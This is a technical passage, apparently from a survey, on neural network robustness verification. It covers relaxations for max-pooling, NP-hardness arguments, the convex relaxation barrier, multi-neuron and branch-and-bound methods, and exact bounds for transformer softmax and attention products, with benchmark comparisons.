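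Ostrovsky and colleagues tested this on three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 units, using Marabou as the solver and a limit of one hour per problem. CNN-Abs solved 573 of 900 problems, and Marabou alone solved 506. On the problems that both solved, CNN-Abs took 15.7% less time on average. CNN-Abs proved 526 properties, 147 of them with the linear program and another 349 with the fully cut network. False properties usually required restoring the whole network. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new planes from that of the cutting. In a small example with two overlapping windows, the planes lower the bound from 7, which is also the interval bound, to 6.5.

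The MaxLin experiments better isolate the effect of the planes, because the methods compared use the same verifier and activation function bounds. The next table gives the average perturbation per pixel that each method could certify, over ten images per network. LeNet is a small classic convolutional network.

| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 |
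| MNIST, LeNet, sigmoid | 0.01684 | 0.02042 | 0.02567 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 |
| TinyImageNet, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

MaxLin's largest gain over CNN-Cert, 110.6%, is in the first row. Changing the plane for one type of layer more than doubled the certified perturbation, with little effect on the running time. On TinyImageNet, the gain over Ti-Lin was only 4%, and each image took about three hours with any of the three methods.

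MaxLin's margin over 3DCertify, which searches for a good plane for each window, was much smaller. On ten of eleven networks, MaxLin's results ranged from 1.4% worse to 6.1% better, and on the eleventh it certified a perturbation 40% larger. It was also up to five times faster, because it computes its plane directly from the bounds.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues also tested PointNets, which classify three-dimensional objects from points on their surface and use max-pooling to combine the points. With 64 points per object, MaxLin verified 47.7% of objects, 3DCertify 40.7%, Ti-Lin 36.1% and DeepPoly 32.6%. With 128 points, MaxLin verified 14.8%, but Ti-Lin verified 2.3%, less than the 4.5% that DeepPoly verified with a constant. With 256 points, no method verified more than 4.5%.

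CAPM's results depend heavily on the dataset. On each of nine combinations of MNIST network, training method and ε, PRIMA, which relaxes several units jointly, verified at least as many images as CAPM but took 3 to 200 times as long. For example, on a normally trained small network at ε = 0.03, PRIMA verified 79% of images at 230 seconds per image, and CAPM verified 65% at 1.1 seconds per image.

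Bai and colleagues report that CAPM was faster and more precise than PRIMA and DeepPoly on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.0024 on a small network, it verified 87.5% of images, while PRIMA verified 26% and DeepPoly 25%. On a larger network, PRIMA took 6.5 days to process 100 images and DeepPoly took three days. CAPM was about 40 times faster than PRIMA and 20 times faster than DeepPoly. PRIMA's relaxation is normally tighter than CAPM's, so CAPM's large lead in precision may partly reflect how the older tools were set up for these networks.

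Both 2024 papers also report better results than α,β-CROWN, but the comparisons reflect the limits of its software at the time more than those of its method. Bai and colleagues found that branch and bound on networks with max-pooling took more than 13 gigabytes of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image, so they counted every image that needed branching as unverified. Under this rule, α,β-CROWN's verified rate on one small MNIST network was 33%, compared with 94% for CAPM.

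More recent papers have added little that is specific to max-pooling. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) speeds up verification by processing several images together, and builds on MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that supports max-pooling layers. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds joint bounds on selected groups of units to Marabou, but tests them on fully connected networks.

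## Why easy layers can still make a hard network

A network can consist entirely of simple layers and still be NP-hard to verify. Whether a layer is simple depends only on that layer and its box. The difficulty comes from the links between layers, because the values at every layer must come from the same network input.

### A hard problem from two easy kinds of layer

For fixed vectors w₁, …, wₘ, consider the function

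|w₁ᵀx| + … + |wₘᵀx|, with every coordinate of x between −1 and 1.

A network can compute f(x) = Σᵢ |wᵢ·x| with an affine layer, a ReLU layer and a second affine layer that adds up the results, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). All three layers are simple, but the maximum of f over the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ is the ∞-to-1 norm of the matrix with rows wᵢ, which is NP-hard to compute.

To prove the hardness, we take any graph and give each node i a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1, and each edge between nodes i and j the term |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The sum of these terms is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. There, an edge contributes 2 if its ends differ and 0 if they agree, so the maximum is twice the largest number of edges we can cut by dividing the nodes into two groups. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

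The maximum of the layer-wise relaxation does not depend on how the edges connect the nodes. For each edge, z = xᵢ − xⱼ lies between −2 and 2, and the two chords allow ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) to reach (1 + z/2) + (1 − z/2) = 2. At x = 0, every edge can reach this value at once. For a triangle, where splitting the nodes into two groups cuts at most two edges, the relaxed maximum is 6 and the true one is 4. For 100 nodes with an edge between every pair, the relaxed maximum is 9,900 and the true one is 5,000.

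### Hardness for sigmoid and ReLU networks

Dvijotham and colleagues argue that verifying a network with one hidden sigmoid layer is NP-hard because it is a sigmoidal programming problem, a type of problem that Udell and Boyd proved NP-hard in 2013. Strictly, this proof is incomplete, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy.

Replacing each |xᵢ − xⱼ| with two steep sigmoids, σ(s(xᵢ − xⱼ − 1.5)) and σ(s(xⱼ − xᵢ − 1.5)), extends the cut argument to sigmoid networks. If xᵢ and xⱼ differ by more than 1, they have opposite signs, so dividing the nodes by sign separates this edge's endpoints. If they differ by 1 or less, both sigmoids are close to zero. The maximum of the sum over all edges is therefore close to the size of the largest cut. For a graph with 1,000 edges, s = 18 keeps the total error to at most about a quarter, so rounding gives the exact answer.

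*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. More precisely, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and unless NP = coNP, some true properties have no short proof for any verifier to find.

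These are worst-case results, and they don't imply that a typical trained network is hard. Dvijotham and colleagues identify one tractable case, a network with one hidden layer of smooth activations whose input may move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Let ν be the length of the gradient at the original input, and let L bound how fast the gradient can change. If ε is below ν/(2L), repeating the step

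x ← original input + ε × (gradient at x)/(length of that gradient)

converges to the true maximum. At half the permitted radius, each step reduces the error to a third or less. This is nearly what a gradient attack does, so for small enough perturbations an attack can be exact. For larger ones, they replace the function with a quadratic approximation that they can maximise exactly, and the resulting error is at most a constant times ε³. They acknowledge that the assumptions exclude most practical situations.

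### How the relaxed value 3 arises

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the relaxation reaches 3 instead of 2 at x = (1, 0), with z₁ = z₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. It allows these impossible values because each pair (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, three quarters of (2, 2) and one quarter of (−2, 0). Only the corners of the input box produce those two points.

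| Input x | z₁ | z₂ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The first ReLU averages the first two rows, and the second ReLU averages the last two. The average input is (0.5, 0.5) for the first and (0.5, −0.5) for the second, so they differ from each other and from the supposed input (1, 0). The relaxation misses this because it tracks only z₁ and z₂, not the inputs that produce them.

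### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call the best bound that layer-wise relaxation can give the "convex relaxation barrier", because no method that relaxes each layer separately in this way can give a tighter one. To find out how much this barrier matters in practice, they computed the best bound for ReLU networks. They solved linear programs for the upper and lower bounds of every hidden unit, then another for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

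The next table gives their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each figure is a bound on the share of test images that an adversary can make the network misclassify. The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time, so its results are ranges.

| Training | ε | Lower bound (PGD) | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Kolter and Wong's fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
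| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Kolter and Wong | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the relaxation exactly improved on the fast bound in every row, but most of the gap remained. For at least 27% of the test images in the third row, the exact solver proved robustness and the best relaxation could not. The gap is small in the last row because that network was trained to make a relaxation of this kind tight.

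In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation they could certify on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful perturbation PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Part of this gap may come from the attack, since PGD can miss a smaller perturbation that works.

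Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness: boxes discard correlations between units in a layer, errors in early boxes carry over to later ones, and every undecided ReLU adds error. A method can get past the barrier by reducing any of these. Semidefinite relaxations, for example, can account for interactions between units in a layer. But these relaxations are not always tighter, and Salman and colleagues did not see how to extend them beyond ReLU.

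### One ReLU together with its affine input

A verifier can keep track of the inputs behind z by treating a ReLU and the affine function that feeds it as one unit. The subproblem becomes

maximise μᵀx − λ·ReLU(wᵀx + b), subject to l ≤ x ≤ u.

This no longer splits by coordinate, but it is still easy. If λ is zero or negative, the second term is the larger of 0 and |λ|(wᵀx + b). The answer is therefore the larger of two linear maxima, each with a closed form:

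- the maximum of μᵀx
- the maximum of (μ + |λ|w)ᵀx + |λ|b

If λ is positive, subtracting λ·ReLU(z) is the same as subtracting αλz with the α between 0 and 1 that makes the result smallest. For a fixed α, the function to maximise is linear, with coefficients μᵢ − αλwᵢ, so its maximum G(α) has a closed form. By the minimax theorem, the answer to the subproblem is the smallest value of G. Since G is convex and changes slope only where a coefficient is zero, at α = μᵢ/(λwᵢ), the verifier can sort these values and go through them in order to find the minimum.

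For example, to maximise x₁ + 0.5x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, the verifier minimises G(α) = |1 − α| + |0.5 − α|. The minimum is 0.5, which the original expression reaches at the input (1, −1). Every α gives a valid upper bound, so the verifier can safely stop early.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the convex hull of this combined unit explicitly. In the running example, the upper side of each hull consists of two planes:

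- a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂
- a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

The earlier chord, 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, is the average of the first two planes, so it is looser than the lower of them. Adding the bounds a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives f(x) ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum.

The improvement can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a ReLU is applied to the sum of n inputs, each between −1 and 1. If half of them are 1 and half are −1, the ReLU outputs 0. The triangle allows outputs up to n/2 at this point, but the combined hull allows only 0, because it is exact at every corner of the box.

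The hull can have a huge number of sides, up to about 1.8 million for a ReLU with 20 inputs. However, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that finding the plane a given point violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs. A verifier can therefore start with the triangles and add planes only where they matter. They built two verifiers this way:

- OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, adds the most violated plane for each ReLU, and solves it again, for three rounds.
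- FastC2V runs a backward pass with lines, carries the worst input forward through the same lines, replaces violated upper lines with better planes, and runs the pass once more.

The next table shows how many images each method verified. They used the first 1,000 test images, except those the network misclassified.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | kPoly | No attack found |
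|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V beat the full triangle program on six of the seven networks tested and was faster on all of them. On the 9 × 200 network, it took 57 seconds per image instead of 2,825. DeepPoly took 5.6 seconds there, so FastC2V's better planes made it about ten times slower than DeepPoly. OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle program. Many images remained undecided (last column), especially on the MNIST networks without special training.

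Better planes for single ReLUs cannot remove the hardness, because the subproblem is easy only for one ReLU at a time. When several ReLUs read the same x, as with overlapping pooling windows, each needs its own copy of x, and the copies can take different values. In the cut problem, the new planes don't help at all, because at x = 0 they still allow every edge to contribute 2.

### Several neurons at once

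Another approach is to relax several ReLUs jointly, but this helps only if the verifier accounts for how their inputs depend on each other. When z₁ and z₂ range over a box, they vary independently, and the joint hull contains the same combinations as the two separate triangles. In the running example, however, the affine layer confines (z₁, z₂) to the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2.

The two chords together give a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 + (z₁ + z₂)/2. To find a better constant, a verifier can maximise a₁ + a₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/2 separately for each combination of on and off states:

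- both on: the expression is x₁, at most 1
- only the first on: x₂, at most 1
- only the second on: −x₂, at most 1
- both off: −x₁, at most 1

The constant is therefore 1, and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. This inequality involves both ReLUs, so a relaxation that handles each ReLU separately does not include it.

Doing this for every group of neurons takes too long on large networks. The partial multi-neuron method of 2026 therefore picks only two or three undecided units from one layer, using a score adapted from GenBaB's rule for choosing splits. The method gives each unit a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, which leaves 4 useful combinations for two units, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, it computes a constant for every set of on and off states, as above, and keeps the weakest constant. A linear program then uses the new inequalities to tighten the boxes.

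The experiments covered 344 robustness problems on fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes each. Marabou solved 202 with its usual initial bounds and 301 with the partial method. When the method covered groups throughout the network, Marabou solved only 94, because computing the inequalities used up the time. Marabou averaged 619 seconds per solved problem with the partial method and 751 with its usual bounds, though the two averages cover different sets of problems.

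Of the 99 extra problems solved, 65 came from one network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98. On a network that mixes ReLU, sign and max-pooling layers, the number solved stayed at 18 of 36.

Even unlimited computation on each layer would not make joint relaxations complete. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove this for the tightest possible layer-wise relaxation, which takes the hull of a whole layer's graph over the set that the previous relaxations allow, instead of over a box. In their example, the first affine layer and its ReLUs compute

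- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which would be zero at u = (1, 1).

No input reaches (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. But inputs do reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), and (1, 1) is halfway between them. Every convex set that contains the reachable points therefore contains (1, 1), so the relaxation's lower bound is at most 0, while the true minimum of the output is 1.

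Mao and colleagues also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. For instance, multiplying the example's output by 100 makes the error at least 100. The result also holds for relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers jointly, and for sigmoid and tanh networks. They show that exactness can be restored either by rewriting the network with extra ReLUs that leave its function unchanged or by dividing the input set into convex pieces. The first method doesn't work with single-neuron relaxations, and the second requires more pieces with them.

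### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input

Branch and bound removes the looseness of one ReLU at a time by fixing the sign of its input z. Suppose the goal is to prove that f never exceeds 2.5 in the running example.

1. Without a split, the bound is 3, which is inconclusive.
2. With z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the bound is 2, which settles this branch.
3. With z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x₁ + x₂. At the input (1, 1) this is 2, and the second ReLU's triangle still allows 1 there, so the bound is again 3.
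4. Splitting the remaining branch on z₂ gives two branches with a bound of 2 each.

Three branches are thus enough to prove the property. In the harder half, the first split helped only once the second was made. A rule that scores splits by their immediate effect can therefore undervalue a split like this.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, address this by simulating two levels of splits before choosing one. The standard rule in α,β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, simulates one level. Looking further ahead takes time, so they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice affects the most branches, and only for 10 or 15 candidates.

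Simulating a split can also show that the verifier doesn't need to split on certain other ReLUs. If a ReLU's input is never negative in either branch, it is never negative in the original problem.

On a benchmark of 235 properties based on activation patterns, lookahead raised the number that Marabou solved from 30 to 47 with one basic splitting rule, and from 19 to 24 with another. With several similar settings, Marabou solved only 36 under the first rule, so part of the larger gain may be specific to the chosen setting. On four MNIST networks, the changes ranged from 3 fewer problems solved to 11 more, out of 500.

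In α,β-CROWN, lookahead mostly saved time. The average speedup was between 15% and 24% on true properties that needed branch and bound. Across all six benchmarks in the results table, the verifier solved only two more problems with lookahead. The overhead is worthwhile only on hard problems. In Marabou, lookahead increased the solving time for one easy property from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds and reduced it for one hard property from 538 to 66 seconds.

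Better bounds and splitting rules delay the exponential growth in the number of branches, but verification is NP-hard, so nobody expects them to eliminate this growth on every network.

### What relaxations can prove exactly

Many different networks compute the same function, and some are much easier to bound than others. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) examine whether every continuous piecewise-linear function, the kind that ReLU networks compute, has at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. They call an analysis precise if it gives the function's exact minimum and maximum over every box of inputs.

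For functions of one variable, the answer depends on the relaxation:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| Linear bounds | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Interval bounds can be exact for monotone functions because a ReLU network can build these functions from steps, using one ReLU to limit each step from below and another to limit it from above. Even for |x|, however, no ReLU network has exact interval bounds on every box. For a convex function, exponentially more networks can be bounded exactly with the triangle relaxation than with linear bounds, which may give training more good solutions to find.

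With two or more variables, the triangle relaxation fails on some very simple functions. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box, even though the exact range of max(x, y) is easy to compute directly. For example, when x and y are between 0 and 1, the obvious network, y + ReLU(x − y), gets an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

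The theorem doesn't apply to the combined hull of a ReLU and its affine input. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call that a single-neuron relaxation, but Baader and colleagues group it with multi-neuron ones because it considers several inputs jointly. For x and y between 0 and 1, the combined hull gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and therefore max(x, y) ≤ 1. It is exact for this network on every box, because the network contains only one ReLU and everything else is affine. Mao and colleagues show that a weak multi-neuron relaxation is exact on a simple network for the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, and doesn't have to get stronger as the number of inputs grows.

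Interval analysis has further limits in classification. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any network that classifies three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, they construct a set of about 1/α points, separated by a distance of 2, for which interval analysis cannot prove that any such network classifies the points robustly at radius α.

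This result is compatible with *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), which proves that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs and every positive tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are correct to within the tolerance on every box. The network can depend on the tolerance, and its bounds don't have to be exact, so a fixed network can still have true properties whose margin is smaller than its interval error. The theorem also doesn't limit the network to a practical size or show that training would find it.

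## Softmax, attention products and layer normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, contain three operations that are harder to verify than the layers covered so far. They multiply hidden values by each other, apply softmax to whole rows of numbers, and divide each vector by its standard deviation. Tables of products are generally not simple to handle, although a single product is. For softmax, part of the layer subproblem has a fast exact solution. Layer normalisation is difficult enough that researchers often remove the division before verifying the network.

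### What an attention layer computes

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as words or square patches of an image, and keeps one vector for each. An attention layer lets every token use information from the others:

1. Affine maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value.
2. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant.
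3. Softmax turns token i's scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j is e^(sⱼ) divided by e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K).
4. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

The affine maps are simple. The products in steps 2 and 4 are new, because both factors depend on the network's input.

### One product is simple, a table of products is not

For a single product, h(x, y) = xy, and the subproblem is to maximise μ₁x + μ₂y − λxy over a box. If y is fixed, the objective is linear in x, so x can move to one end of its interval without lowering the value. The same is true of y when x is fixed, so the verifier can find the maximum by evaluating only the box's four corners.

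Attention computes a whole table of products in which every query meets every key. Suppose each query qᵢ and each key kⱼ is a single number between −1 and 1. With μ = 0, the subproblem is to maximise a sum of terms Mᵢⱼqᵢkⱼ, where M = −λ. For given keys, the best choice of queries turns this into

the sum over i of |Mᵢ₁k₁ + … + Mᵢ_K k_K|,

whose maximum is the NP-hard matrix norm from the previous section. So the full table isn't simple unless P = NP.

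As with overlapping pooling windows, the verifier can give every product its own copies of its factors. This makes the layer simple but loosens the bound. For two queries and two keys, consider

q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂ = q₁(k₁ + k₂) + q₂(k₁ − k₂).

This never exceeds 2, because |k₁ + k₂| + |k₁ − k₂| is at most 2. With separate copies, each of the four products can reach 1, which gives a bound of 4. No multipliers can improve this bound, because when all four numbers are zero, the convex hull of each product's graph allows any output between −1 and 1.

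### Four planes around a product

Let x lie between a and b, and y between c and d. The factors x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are never negative, so neither are their products. Multiplying them out gives four bounds, known in optimisation as McCormick bounds:

- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac
- xy ≥ dx + by − bd
- xy ≤ dx + ay − ad
- xy ≤ cx + by − bc

Together, these planes describe the convex hull of the graph of xy exactly. Every point on the graph is a weighted average of the four points above the corners of the box, so the hull is a tetrahedron with these planes as its faces. At the centre of the box, both lower planes are (b − a)(d − c)/4 below the true product, so halving both intervals reduces this gap to a quarter of its size.

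A backward pass can use only one lower plane and one upper plane. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, prove that the first lower plane and the first upper plane enclose the least possible volume. However, the other two planes enclose the same volume, so minimising volume doesn't favour either pair.

The choice of lower plane can matter a great deal. When a token attends to itself, its query and key depend on the same vector. In the extreme case, both equal x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product, x², is never negative, but the first lower plane becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3. Plain intervals give a lower bound of −1, as does averaging the two lower planes, −2x − 1 and 2x − 1.

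Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, search for such averages. They write the lower of the two upper planes as

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

and replace the ReLU with its adjustable lower line, which has a slope α between 0 and 1. The result is (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, and the lower planes work the same way. The average of two valid planes is obviously valid, so the ReLU isn't needed for soundness. It does allow the verifier to reuse methods for choosing ReLU slopes. α = 0 reproduces the 2020 method.

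BuFFeT has two versions. One tunes every α by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does, and the other uses the common rule that compares two areas. But with the ranges given in the paper, the ReLU's input always runs from −w to w, where w = (b − a)(d − c), so the two areas are equal and the comparison is always a tie. The second version's reported gains presumably come from how the program computes the ranges or breaks ties.

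Liu and colleagues tested both versions on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive. They perturbed the vector of one word and measured the largest perturbation each method could certify. With one layer, the results were close to those of the 2020 method. With six layers, the tuned version certified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, a small four-layer language model, the gain was up to 2.7 times. These figures are best cases, not averages. Tuning also took much longer. On one dataset, the average time for the six-layer network rose from 11 seconds to 974. The only baseline was the 2020 method, which doesn't tune anything, so the experiments don't compare BuFFeT with other verifiers that tune their bounds.

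### Dividing is slightly harder than multiplying

Softmax and layer normalisation both divide one uncertain number by another. For x/y with y positive, checking the corners isn't enough. If x and y both lie between 1 and 2, x/y + y/2 is at least 1.5 at every corner, but about 1.414 at x = 1 and y = √2. Since x/y is linear in x, the optimum is still on one of the two edges where x is at an end of its interval. On each edge, the expression has at most one turning point as y varies, and a simple formula gives its location. A single division therefore passes the test too, with at most two more points to check than a product.

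Shi and colleagues also warn that checking corners isn't enough for division, but their numerical example is wrong. They place a minimum at (0.1, 0.1), where the expression is 0, but it is −0.5 at the corner (0.05, 0.05). They avoid the issue by bounding 1/y with two lines and then treating the division as the product x · (1/y).

### Vertex-Softmax

Each of softmax's K outputs depends on all K inputs. With μ = 0, the layer subproblem is to minimise λᵀsoftmax(s) over a box of scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this exactly by sorting the entries of λ and checking K + 1 candidates.

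Write yⱼ for e^(sⱼ), which turns the box of scores into a box of positive numbers. The quantity to minimise is then

R = (λ₁y₁ + … + λ_K y_K)/(y₁ + … + y_K),

the average of the λs with weights yⱼ. Now vary one yᵢ and hold the others fixed. Let A be the sum of the other terms in the numerator and D the sum of the other terms in the denominator. Then

R = (λᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), with slope (λᵢD − A)/(yᵢ + D)².

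The slope's numerator doesn't contain yᵢ, so R is increasing, decreasing or constant over the whole interval. In each case, yᵢ can move to one end of its interval without raising R. If we start from any optimal point and do this for each coordinate in turn, we reach a corner of the box that is also optimal.

A box with K coordinates has 2ᴷ corners, but most can't be optimal. Raising a score moves the average R towards that score's λᵢ. At the minimum, every score whose λᵢ is below R must therefore be at its upper bound, and every score whose λᵢ is above R at its lower bound. If λᵢ equals R, either bound gives the same R. If the verifier sorts the scores by ascending λᵢ, the first m are at their upper bounds and the rest at their lower bounds, for some m from 0 to K.

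For example, suppose λ = (1, 2, 4) and each of the three scores lies between 0 and ln 3, so each y lies between 1 and 3.

| m | y₁, y₂, y₃ | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 7/3 ≈ 2.333 |
| 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 9/5 = 1.8 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 13/7 ≈ 1.857 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 7/3 ≈ 2.333 |

The minimum is 1.8. Bounding each softmax output separately gives a looser lower bound. Each weight lies between 1/7 and 3/5, and adding up the terms' lower bounds gives only 1/7 + 2/7 + 4/7 = 1. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 raises the bound to 1.686, still below 1.8.

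Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than linearly in K. With 16 scores, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 114 milliseconds for checking all 65,536 corners.

### Only half of the subproblem

The theorem covers the case μ = 0, but the full subproblem, maximising μᵀs − λᵀsoftmax(s), can have its optimum in the interior of the box. With two scores, the first softmax output is the sigmoid of s₁ − s₂. If s₂ is fixed at 0 and s₁ lies between −4 and 4, then μ = (0.1, 0) and λ = (1, 0) give the earlier sigmoid example, in which checking only the endpoints is unsound.

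The remaining problem is manageable when no entry of μ is negative. Fixing the sum of the yⱼ then leaves a concave function to maximise under one linear constraint, so the verifier only has to search over values of the sum. If μ has negative entries, the function is no longer concave and this argument fails.

Setting μ to zero removes the multipliers from the constraints that link the scores to the network's input, so the verifier uses only the interval of each score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method restricted to λ and these intervals can give a tighter bound. A method that passes linear functions of the scores back to the input uses more information, so its bound can still be tighter.

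### Vertex-Softmax inside a verifier

Vertex-CROWN uses CROWN to bound every attention score. It also computes a lower bound on the contribution of each token's value to the classification margin (the right class's score minus a wrong one's), and uses these lower bounds as λ. Replacing the contributions with their lower bounds is safe because softmax weights are never negative. The verifier then solves one softmax problem for each row of attention scores and adds up the results.

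The share of images certified rose sharply on small MNIST classifiers with one attention layer. The percentages in this table cover only images the network classified correctly.

| Task | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Two classes, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
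| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two-class task, telling zeros from ones, is very easy, and the absolute gains are much smaller when the network has to distinguish all ten digits.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tested full blocks, which have a skip connection and a small ReLU network after the attention layer. For each wrong class, they computed both bounds and kept the better one. This raised certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02. The network classified 70.8% of the unperturbed images correctly, so most of the correctly classified images remained uncertified. At ε = 0.01, where the score intervals are narrower, certified accuracy rose only from 45.6% to 48.4%.

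Preparing the inputs to the softmax problems took much longer than solving them. On full blocks for MNIST, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for plain CROWN. Sorting and checking took about 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds.

Vertex-CROWN had mixed results against stronger methods. It certified 15 of 24 small synthetic problems, while α-CROWN and α,β-CROWN's branch and bound certified 12 each. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 seconds per problem, α-CROWN took 1.5, and branch and bound took 268. On an attention block with a skip connection at ε = 0.03, α-CROWN certified 41.0% and Vertex-CROWN 33.7%. In that test, α-CROWN's tuning of bounds across the whole network helped more than Vertex-CROWN's exact solution of the softmax step.

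### Where the remaining looseness comes from

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi name four sources of looseness that exact softmax optimisation can't remove:

- The score intervals ignore correlations. All the scores for a token depend on the same query, so the worst corner of the box may be impossible.
- The verifier bounds the values separately from the scores, although both depend on the same input.
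- It finds the worst case for each row of scores separately, and a single input may not produce all of these worst cases at once.
- The layers after attention need relaxations of their own.

These effects could be measured on tiny networks by evaluating a dense grid of inputs. In a network with a single row of scores, the total gap was 0.205, of which the values caused 0.157 and the score intervals 0.048. In another, with a ReLU network after the attention layer, the later layers accounted for the whole measured gap of 0.625. Exact softmax bounds therefore matter most when the score intervals are wide and few layers follow the attention layer.

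All these networks had only one attention block and no layer normalisation. The reported certificates were also computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A slower version with safe rounding exists for the softmax step but not for the whole verifier.

### Earlier bounds on softmax

Before 2026, verifiers bounded the softmax outputs without using λ. Shi and colleagues build each output from operations they already know how to bound. They bound each exponential with one line above and one below, add these lines to bound the denominator, bound its reciprocal, and multiply.

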